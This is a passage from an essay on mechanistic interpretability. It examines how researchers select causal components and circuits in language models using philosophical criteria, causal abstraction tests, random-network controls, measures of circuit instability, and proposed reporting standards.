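| Half the time | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
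| As often as in those texts | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

M is the more specific cause over all text, but G is more specific on the task dataset. Switching both components on half the time makes the interventions neutral, but the ranking still reverses because the background conditions come from different texts.

Specificity can also favour components that most people would call machinery. Weber points out that if we kept the mRNA fixed and changed which amino acid each tRNA carries, swapping tRNAs during the process where necessary, we could make a huge range of proteins. By Woodward's definition, this makes tRNA about as specific as mRNA. GPT-2's first MLP may be similar, because replacing its output at the right position could well change which name the model writes. If so, the MLP would also be highly specific, and specificity would give no reason to leave it out of the explanation.

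Weber's solution is to consider only biologically normal interventions, which are changes that natural processes could produce and the organism would survive. Mutations change DNA sequences all the time, but the code that tRNAs carry out is almost the same in all living things.

The closest equivalent in a network is probably to allow only component states that ordinary text produces. In the example network, this excludes switching B on, because B fires only when an experimenter intervenes. This restriction doesn't help us choose between M and G, since ordinary text can put each of them in both states. Someone must also decide what counts as ordinary text.

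Biologists also distinguish "instructive" causes from "permissive" ones, such as a protein that only triggers the growth of a whole body part. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores whether specificity can explain the difference. In a network of on/off components, G and M are both switches, so the distinction gives little reason to call only G permissive. It should be more useful for a head that can copy any of hundreds of names.

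Even for DNA, specificity may explain only part of how biologists select causes. Farrell's *Causal selection in context* argues that specificity accounts for the special status of genes when the effect is close to the DNA, such as an RNA molecule, but that we must also consider effects much further downstream. For the development of traits, the paper's 2025 version traces explanatory aims to the established theories and practices of research programmes.

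### Stability and the range of backgrounds

We can measure how stable a component's effect is by switching the component on and checking how often Y follows as everything else varies. In the example network, switching M on produces Y in 95% of backgrounds drawn from all text, because G is usually on, but switching G on produces Y in only 10%, because the cue is usually missing. M's effect is therefore more stable, which agrees with the intuitive choice of M.

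On the task dataset, where 99% of prompts contain the cue, the figure for M is still 95%, but the figure for G rises to 99%. Stability therefore depends on the reference distribution as much as normality does. They share this dependence because these figures are also the sufficiency terms in K, the measure of causal strength.

B also scores 95%, although it did nothing in the run we want to explain. As with the purpose rule, we have to check separately that a component was an actual cause.

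We could avoid frequencies by counting every possible background once. If a background is a combination of states of the other two components, switching M on produces Y in two of four backgrounds, and switching G on does so in three. If we describe backgrounds by whether the cue is present and whether G would be on, switching on either M or G produces Y in half of them. So counting backgrounds equally means we have to choose variables instead of texts, and that choice is no easier to justify.

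Stability can still improve on K in some cases. Woodward lists "robust sufficiency" as a possible rationale for causal selection, and thinks one interpretation of it can handle a case where K does worse than choosing the best target for intervention. In the earlier example of malnutrition and infection, malnutrition leads to death in 65% of backgrounds, because there are ten infections to catch, while any one infection leads to death in only about 30%. Stability therefore selects malnutrition, as a public health researcher probably would. These percentages also depend on the population, and would be different in a country with little malnutrition and many more infections.

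### Proportionality and causal economy

The usual example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "the card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

Information theory can make the idea more precise. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the output occurs exactly when the value is above 0. The exact value carries 2 bits of information, but the output can be predicted perfectly from whether the value is above 0, which carries only 0.81 bits. The other 1.19 bits are irrelevant to the output. Gebharter (2023) uses similar tools in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, but acknowledges that many philosophers consider proportionality problematic or ill-defined.

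In the example network, "M was on" is too narrow by this standard, because Y doesn't depend on M when B is free to fire. Y does depend on whether at least one of them is on, so "M or B was on" is more proportional. However, that description doesn't identify which component carried the cue in the original run.

We could go further and say that Y occurred because G was on and so was either M or B. This matches Y exactly and holds in every background, but it only repeats the rule for Y. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises this kind of worry about Woodward's account of explanation and considers whether proportionality or stability can solve the problem. One risk is that the account will recommend explanations so high-level that they are "virtually vacuous".

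Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, instead proposes balancing abstraction against stability. *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, also by Franklin-Hall, describes this as looking for the "biggest-bang-for-your-buck". This means weighing the detail needed to describe a cause against how much more robust the cause makes the effect.

By this standard, M is the better cause to cite over all text and G is the better one on the task dataset, because each raises the probability of Y more in that setting. Over all text, citing G as well as M raises that probability from 95% to 100%, but we can't decide whether G is worth adding without a rule for how much extra stability justifies the extra detail.

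Weber doubts that causal economy can answer the parity thesis, because mRNA and tRNA seem to make the protein about equally robust and to require about the same amount of description. M and B tie for a similar reason. Causal economy still explains why we shouldn't simply maximise stability. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose view Ross discusses in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, held that the amount of detail in a scientific explanation is a matter of taste. A fixed rule for how much added stability justifies how much added detail would prove him wrong, but the facts about the example network don't determine one.

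### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal way to test a description of a network at a chosen level. The test starts with a high-level model (a simple algorithm that might describe the network) and a mapping from groups of activations to the algorithm's variables. The explanation leaves out activations that don't correspond to any variable.

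Researchers test the mapping between a network's activations and a high-level model with interchange interventions, which patch one group of activations from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. They then make the corresponding change in the high-level model and check whether it gives the same output as the network. The proportion of tests in which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

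Suppose our high-level model of the example network has a single variable C, which copies the cue, and the rule Y = G and C. We could map C to M alone, or to M and B together, counting C as on if either is on. Suppose also that the base text has the cue and turns G on, while the source text has no cue. The high-level model predicts that replacing C with its value from the source text will turn Y off. If we map C to M alone, this prediction is wrong because B fires. If we map C to both components, we turn both off and the prediction is right. The table shows the IIA of each mapping when we draw base and source texts independently.

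| Components mapped to C | Four kinds of text equally common | All text | Task dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| M and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test identifies the better mapping, but on the task dataset the worse one scores 99%, because nearly every source text contains the cue and the intervention rarely changes anything. So a high IIA is good evidence only if the test includes enough interventions that could reveal a mistake.

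IIA also doesn't determine which level of description to choose. The network's complete wiring would score 100% too, and so would a model with only the inputs and the output, since it has no intermediate variables to test.

In trained networks, the variables of an algorithm rarely match separate groups of neurons. One common test is hierarchical equality, where a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that earlier work failed to find this algorithm in a trained network by grouping its neurons, but found it after rotating the activations into new coordinates.

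### Two inputs that always agree

*Causal Abstraction* requires a network and an algorithm to respond alike to interventions, but this doesn't guarantee that they work the same way. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a network with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output.

In a simple version, an inner unit H copies the input x₁, the output copies H, and a second input x₂ has no effect. The high-level model is a chain from one input to an inner variable to the output. Suppose we map its inner variable to H but its input to x₂. The model then wrongly implies that x₂ causes the output. It still passes every test, because the interventions change only H and the two inputs always have the same value.

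Testing the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) would expose the mistaken model, because its predictions for them are wrong. One commenter suggests allowing explanations that hold only for a narrow set of inputs, as long as they state the condition x₁ = x₂. The author replies that the model's predictions would then be correct, but it still wouldn't be a good account of the mechanism.

The author seems right about this, because the wiring determines which input matters even if the inputs never differ. In practice, researchers can usually break the correlation once they notice it, as the MIB prompts do for the right name and its position. The harder cases are correlations that nobody notices, or that can be broken only with inputs so unusual that the network may process them differently.

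### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general problem. It proves that if the mapping can be as complex as we like, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

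If a layer preserves everything about the input, a complex enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and produce activations that make the network give that output. The mapping can then perform most of the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a complex nonlinear mapping, this algorithm reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights. On hierarchical equality, a small network with random weights reached over 80%.

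Linear mappings gave more believable results. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear mapping's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training, whereas the most complex mapping scored close to 100% throughout. Because of this, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model encodes the information linearly, but they say they can't formally justify the inference. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves.

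Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which threatened to trivialize claims about what a physical system computes. They accept the theorem as a result about implementation, and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm if the mapping lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory.

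They think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging sameness, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A mapping fitted to a narrow set of examples gives us no reason to expect success on new cases. They also knew of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found nonlinear codes in small recurrent networks.

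One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. When they trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. But their mappings generalised to new prompts of the kind they were trained on, so we still have to decide how much the test cases should differ from the training cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that good explanations suit the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. On their view, the right level of description depends partly on the user's purpose, even though the network determines whether a given description predicts well.

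### What researchers can measure in language models

Stability is the easiest of the three properties to measure, because we can repeat the same intervention on as many kinds of text as we like. Examples include the transfer of Makou and colleagues' circuits between rare and common words and the test on unseen names. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. Each result supports a claim about stability only over the texts tested.

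Most measurements of specificity use a different sense of the word, in which a specific cause has few other effects. The net score in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' study is an example, since it subtracts damage to other tasks. Measuring specificity in Woodward's sense would mean patching many values into a head and recording how precisely they determine the next token. This is feasible for a limited set of values, such as those from prompts with 100 different names, but the result would depend on the set. A name mover might score highly when the prompts differ in their names and poorly when they differ in their verbs.

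Proportionality is the hardest to measure. IIA can show that a description is accurate, but not that it contains the right amount of detail. Sutter and colleagues provide the closest evidence by comparing IIA across mappings of increasing complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler mappings became sufficient as training progressed, which suggests that the model was coming to represent the relevant distinction more directly. However, the experiments kept the algorithm fixed. To measure proportionality, researchers would also have to vary the algorithm's level of detail and find the point where more detail no longer improves its predictions.

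## Whether the selection reflects the model or the researcher

Each of the six rules needs a setting before it can pick out components of the example network. Even stability and specificity, which seemed to need nothing from outside the network, picked out different components over all text than on the task dataset. A published selection may therefore reflect the researcher more than the model.

That suspicion can mean three things. The mildest is dependence, which means that a different setting would have given a different answer. This can be true even if the researcher stated the setting openly. Arbitrariness is more serious, and means that the researcher had no good reason to prefer that setting to others. The most serious is bias, which means that the researcher chose the setting because it gave the expected answer.

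A selection can be arbitrary without being biased. Wang and colleagues wrote that they chose eight backup heads "arbitrarily", but this is a small point and nothing suggests bias. The study of balanced parentheses kept every MLP because a wider search would have required too many resources, but that reason has no bearing on whether the MLPs belong in the explanation.

A researcher can bias the selection without being dishonest. Suppose the first ablation baseline gives a circuit that makes no sense. The researcher assumes there is a bug, tries another baseline, and stops when the heads do something recognisable. Each step is reasonable, but the researcher would not have given the same scrutiny to a circuit that looked right the first time.

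### Six rules under two settings

In the table, we apply each rule to the example network twice, changing only the setting. For the abnormal cause, we keep B turned off so that it cannot take over from M.

| Rule | Setting | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cause | Alternative states we allow | Any state: G and M | Only states from a text with no cue and G on: M |
| Smallest set | Ablation baseline | Zero: {G, M} or {G, B} | Cue-free values: {M} or {B} |
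| Abnormal cause | Reference distribution | All text: M | Task dataset: G |
| Difference from a comparison case | Foil | Text with no cue and G on: M | Garbled text: G |
| Purpose | Purpose | Remove Y and nothing else: M and B | Stop Y at any cost: G |
| Most stable cause | Reference distribution | All text: M | Task dataset: G |

Every answer changes, and in four of the rows the two answers have no component in common. But only the smallest-set rule can return B without M. A researcher who wanted to report M alone could find a setting that allows it under any of the six rules, but only because M carried the cue. If M had no connection to the output, none of these settings would select it. So even a biased report of M contains some information about the network, though it gives the reader no reason to think that M matters more than G.

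Woodward accepts that different causal judgments reflect different interests, but he doesn't think this threatens their objectivity. Once someone specifies a goal or a causal question, it is often an objective matter whether an answer is correct. That seems right about the table, since anyone who disputes one of its entries has made a mistake about the wiring or the arithmetic.

However, this reply starts from a fixed question. It doesn't help a reader who wonders why the researcher chose a garbled comparison text, or who suspects that the researcher tried three texts and published the one that selected M. Either way, the answer would be correct for the stated setting. Woodward also sets aside selection in science, where researchers can invent comparison cases much more freely than someone asking about a house fire.

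### Taking the setting from outside

A researcher could answer the charge of arbitrariness by taking the setting from a source that he or she doesn't control.

The normality and stability rules need frequencies, and a model's pretraining data is an obvious source. Nobody can adjust those frequencies after training, and they helped to shape the components. But someone still has to decide which part of the data counts. Woodward says that, on the view that people select the best target for intervention, the relevant frequencies come from "situations similar to the actual one". For a prompt about Mary and John, these could be all text, all English sentences, or only sentences that mention two people. A repeated name is probably much more common in the last group than in the first. Many developers also train their models further on conversations that are very different from the pretraining data,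 and many don't publish either dataset.

Deployment data would suit readers who care about how people use the model. But prompts differ between products and change over time, so under the normality rule, a company could change the selected cause by selling the same model to different customers. Analysts would also have to decide whether to give equal weight to each request or to each user.

A benchmark with fixed prompts, such as MIB, leaves researchers less freedom. They can't change the comparison prompts to get a more attractive circuit when they test a new method. This protects well against bias in later studies but less well against arbitrariness, because the benchmark's builders had to choose the prompts. MIB's evaluation prompts for indirect objects hide the heads that act just after a name's first occurrence, and will hide them from every team that uses the benchmark. When those teams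 agree, it may be partly because they used the same prompts.

We could also take the output foil from the model's ranking, by comparing its top answer with its second-ranked token, which it came close to giving. But that token may be uninteresting, such as the same word with a capital letter, and it may vary so much between prompts that an average over them mixes several questions. The researcher also still has to choose the input foil, and changing that alone changed the answer in the example network.

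Stating an engineering goal fixes the purpose, and other people can check whether the selected components help achieve it. The researcher still has to decide how to weigh side effects, and can easily choose a goal to fit a circuit that is already finished.

None of these sources removes all of the researcher's freedom, but a researcher can commit to one before knowing which component it will favour. This reduces bias more than it reduces arbitrariness, because committing to a source early doesn't make it a good one.

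### Explanations of random networks

In the example network, the settings mostly change which real cause we report. In a large network, the method could also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain, which is worse.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had made many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a method finds an explanation in a system that contains no relevant mechanism. It cites earlier studies that used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction and found plausible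 explanations of random neural networks.

In one of its own experiments, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. At every layer, the probes on the trained model did much better than guessing, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish their performance from that of the probes on the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

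A third experiment tried to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept a small Pythia model's trained embeddings, the numbers it first assigns to each token, and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was clear by the end of the network.

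Much of what these probes found therefore came from the words themselves, not from the computation in the later layers or the researcher's expectations. This evidence bears only indirectly on circuits, because probes don't test what causes the output. Comparing a circuit with random networks also wouldn't settle most questions of selection. For example, M and G are both real causes of Y, and the comparison can't show which of them to report.

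### An explanation as a fitted model

The paper also proposes a general framework, which treats an explanation as a simple model fitted to the network's answers to certain questions. The researcher has to specify three things:

- μ, a distribution over questions, such as what the output would be if we ablated a particular head;
- E, the set of explanations we are willing to consider, such as all subgraphs of the network;
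- D, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's answer.

The best explanation is the member e of E with the lowest average error,

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where the average is over questions q drawn from μ. Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are both special cases, each with its own set of questions.

Once the researcher has fixed μ, E and D, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". This is much like Woodward's reply and has the same limitation. The paper acknowledges that the framework doesn't stop a researcher from choosing all three so that a favourite explanation comes out best. It asks only that researchers report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

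Even then, there may be no single best explanation. The paper describes a network in which two components, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output Y is on if either of them is on. If we set ablated components to zero and compare only outputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the full network on every input. If we prefer smaller circuits, {A} and {B} still tie. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. The paper recommends reporting it.

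Testing more interventions rules out the circuits {A} and {B}. If we switch A on when X is off, Y comes on, but {B} leaves out A and so wrongly predicts that Y stays off. {A} fails in the same way when we switch B on. Only {A, B} predicts Y correctly in every test.

We can do the same with the example network, where {G, M} and {G, B} tie if the baseline is zero. If we switch M off in a text with the cue and G on, B fires and Y stays on, which {G, M} gets wrong. If we switch M on in a text with no cue and G on, Y comes on, which {G, B} gets wrong. Only {G, M, B} gets every case right. In both networks, the extra questions lead to a unique explanation by forcing us to include every component, which leaves nothing to select.

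The choice of questions can also determine whether G belongs in the explanation. Suppose we give ablated components their cue-free values, so that G stays on, and ask only about interventions on M and B in texts where G is on. Then we can answer every question with {M, B} alone. If we add one text that has the cue but leaves G off, {M, B} wrongly predicts Y.

A researcher can make a perfect explanation unique by restricting E. For example, if we leave B off the list of possible components, {G, M} is the only perfect circuit with zeros as the baseline. Dropping questions can't have this effect, because any explanation that answers the longer list also answers the shorter one. Readers worried about bias should therefore check which explanations the researcher never considered.

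### How much causal scores vary

Chance also affects the selection, because researchers can test only a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the indirect-object and year-comparison tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half of its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

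They conclude that an edge's causal effect is not a fixed property. But variation between prompts can be part of the mechanism. In the example network with B held off, switching M off removes Y in 9.5% of all text and changes nothing in the rest, so the standard deviation of the effect is about three times its mean, even though M follows an exact rule. On the task dataset, the standard deviation is only a quarter of the mean. Large variation between prompts may therefore show that a component matters more for some prompts than others, rather than that the measurement is unreliable. The additional variation in the estimated scores is more worrying, because comparison with the exact scores shows that it doesn't come from the model.

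Méloux and colleagues also repeated the whole circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either one. The overlap was 79% with newly generated datasets and 80% with reworded prompts. Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating new datasets did, though other differences between the datasets, such as their size, might be part of the reason. The circuits from resampled data also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, so their instability may not be good evidence about circuits that match the model better.

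Their comparison of settings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is more relevant to arbitrariness and bias. They tried seven configurations, varying the baseline and the methods for estimating scores and combining them across prompts. On the year-comparison task, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs. But one of these six had 10 edges and shared only about three of them with another, which had 28. A researcher who tried all seven configurations could choose from six quite different circuits with about the same accuracy, and readers of the resulting paper would not know. The other two tasks are less informative because every circuit disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of inputs.

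The strength of an intervention can matter too. When the researchers created comparison inputs by adding random noise to GPT-2's embeddings, the circuit they found depended on how much noise they added. They say all this instability is consistent with there being no unique circuit but doesn't prove it, since larger samples and better estimates might remove some of the variation.

Random variation makes bias easier, even though it doesn't favour any particular answer. Suppose a researcher expects to find a certain head, and that head appears in a circuit by chance 20% of the time. If the researcher tries seven configurations with independent results, the head has a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of appearing at least once. Real configurations share a model and a dataset, so the true figure would probably be lower.

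### Whether the variables are subjective

A more radical objection is that researchers make their most subjective choice when they define the variables, before they choose any of these settings. Causal methods can measure the effect of one variable on another only after both have been defined, and they don't show which definitions are right. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. The question is unclear until they say how people would lose weight, because dieting, surgery and illness have different effects on survival.

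In the example network, we could combine M and B into the single variable C, as in the causal abstraction test. With no backup to hold off, the normality rule would then rank C above G over all text.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers measure it. They suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding all the neurons that responded to it selectively. Anyone who assumed that selective neurons were the right unit would have missed this. Similarly, the interchange interventions on the example network counted against mapping C to M alone.

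This is a good reply to the claim that any set of variables is as good as any other, but it doesn't show that only one set is acceptable. A description in terms of C and G passes the same tests as one in terms of M, B and G. Which is better depends on whether the reader needs to know that there is a backup.

### The realist reply

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is a right explanation for researchers to find. A network generalises to new data because it has learned some of the structure in its training data. They think its internal computations therefore already contain an explanation of its behaviour, and call the ideal version of this the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if the activations it implies at each layer closely match the model's own, whereas ordinary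 faithfulness compares only the outputs.

In the example network, this stricter test lets us reject {G, B} without first choosing a foil or a purpose. With zeros as the baseline, {G, M} and {G, B} always produce the same output. But {G, B} misdescribes what happens in the intact network. It implies that M is off and B is on whenever the cue is present, when in fact M is on and B is off.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers can find the ur-explanation. They adapt a well-known argument for scientific realism, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if our best theories were not at least approximately true. First, they argue that because neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, their representations probably correspond to something in the world. Second, they argue that if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer,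 and interventions confirm that these are real representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

The weak point is that an explanation's success is surprising only if it could easily have failed. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible mappings fitted networks with random weights, and a researcher who tries enough explanations will probably find one that fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly anticipate this problem. They recommend statistical tests for circuits but suspect that the significance levels used in practice are much too weak. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that realists should care whether the evidence singles out one explanation, since otherwise they can't know they have found the true one.

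When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose between them by explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop criteria of this kind for interpretability in a companion paper. Simplicity could help us choose between M and B, because M's rule ("on when X is on") is shorter than B's ("on when X is on and M is off"). But this works only if we measure simplicity by the length of the rules. If we count components, {G, M} and {G, B} still tie. In the network where A and B are interchangeable, neither measure breaks the tie. The definition of simplicity is therefore another setting, though researchers could agree on it before looking at any particular network.

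Realism also doesn't tell us which true causes to leave out. M and G would both be part of the ur-explanation of Y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for someone depends on the concepts they already have and what they want to do. Guaranteeing that a model is safe, for example, requires a more precise explanation than steering it does. Their position is therefore closer to Woodward's than it first appears, because although the model determines which explanations are true, the reader's goals help determine how much of the truth to report.

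### Tests for arbitrariness and bias

Psychologists responded to a series of failed replications partly by registering their analyses in advance. Interpretability researchers could do the same by writing down their foil, baseline and cut-off before running an experiment. This is the simplest protection against bias, although researchers could still choose arbitrary settings. It also doesn't suit exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what to look for. In that case, they could explore with half of their prompts, then fix the settings and test the result on the other half.

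When the choice of setting is arbitrary, it is better to show the results under several. In the example network, saying that M ranks above G whenever fewer than 95% of texts contain the cue is more informative than giving either ranking alone. If the results disagree, the reason may be worth knowing. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing normally, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The results differed because sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream. Researchers who had tried only one kind of intervention would not have discovered this.

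Random networks test whether the method can find an explanation where none exists. If we run the same method on N random networks, we can calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (N + 1)

With 20 random networks, p can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048, so a basic test doesn't need hundreds of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests controls that need less compute, such as randomising one block of the network or rotating the activations at one layer. Each control tests something slightly different, so researchers should say which one they used.

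Researchers can also select components using some interventions and then predict the results of others. If M carried the cue, disabling B in the original run should change nothing, and disabling M and B together should remove Y. Both predictions are correct. If B had carried the cue, disabling B should have removed Y or at least required M to take over, but M was already on. However, someone who reported only G could also make correct predictions, for example that disabling G removes Y. Researchers can therefore use held-out interventions to rule out a false explanation, but not to choose between true ones.

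The most direct test of bias would give different expectations to people who study the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a neuroimaging study in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question. This suggests that analysts' choices can greatly affect the results, but it does not suggest that their expectations determined those choices.

A suitable experiment could use a small model trained to implement a known circuit. The organisers would tell some teams that attention heads probably implement most of the circuit, tell others that MLPs do, and give the rest no hint. If teams given a hint reported the suggested components more often than teams without one, their expectations must have influenced the result. Repeating the experiment with fixed analysis settings would show whether the influence came from the choice of settings or from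 how teams interpreted their findings. Because the organisers would know the true circuit, they could also check whether hints made teams more or less accurate. AI agents could run many such analyses cheaply, though they might not respond to hints as human researchers do.

Some methods build in researchers' expectations. *MechRL*, for example, checks for components that researchers had already identified. This is a reasonable way to catch a broken search, but it makes it harder to show that the earlier researchers were wrong.

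### What a report should state

Joshi and colleagues recommend that every interpretability claim specify an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. They also recommend stating which interventions the claim covers and which other explanations the evidence can't rule out.

Joshi and colleagues used language models to compare 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to say more than the method supports, for instance when a patching experiment leads to a claim about "the" circuit. This estimate depends on the procedure. When the main annotating model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9%, and different models agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. It is better evidence that researchers should write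 "a circuit" until they have ruled out the alternatives.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80%, though their own average is 56%. They also want researchers to justify their settings and disclose when a mechanism appears under only some of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the best explanation's remaining error, any other explanations that fit equally well, a measure of uncertainty, and the results of random controls. It says papers need not use its notation, but researchers should be able to say what they chose if asked.

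To check a causal selection, a reader also needs to know which causes the researcher found and then left out. For the example network, a short report could say:

1. M and G both caused Y on this text. B was off and did not contribute.
2. We report M because it differs between this text and the comparison text, while G does not.
3. The comparison text has no cue and leaves G on. We chose it before running the experiment because most text without Y is of this kind.
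4. If we had used a garbled text that switches G off, we would have reported G.
5. B takes over if M fails, so disabling M alone will not remove Y.

For a real model, the report would also need to state the cut-off, the uncertainty in each score, and how many configurations the researcher tried, including those that gave a different answer.
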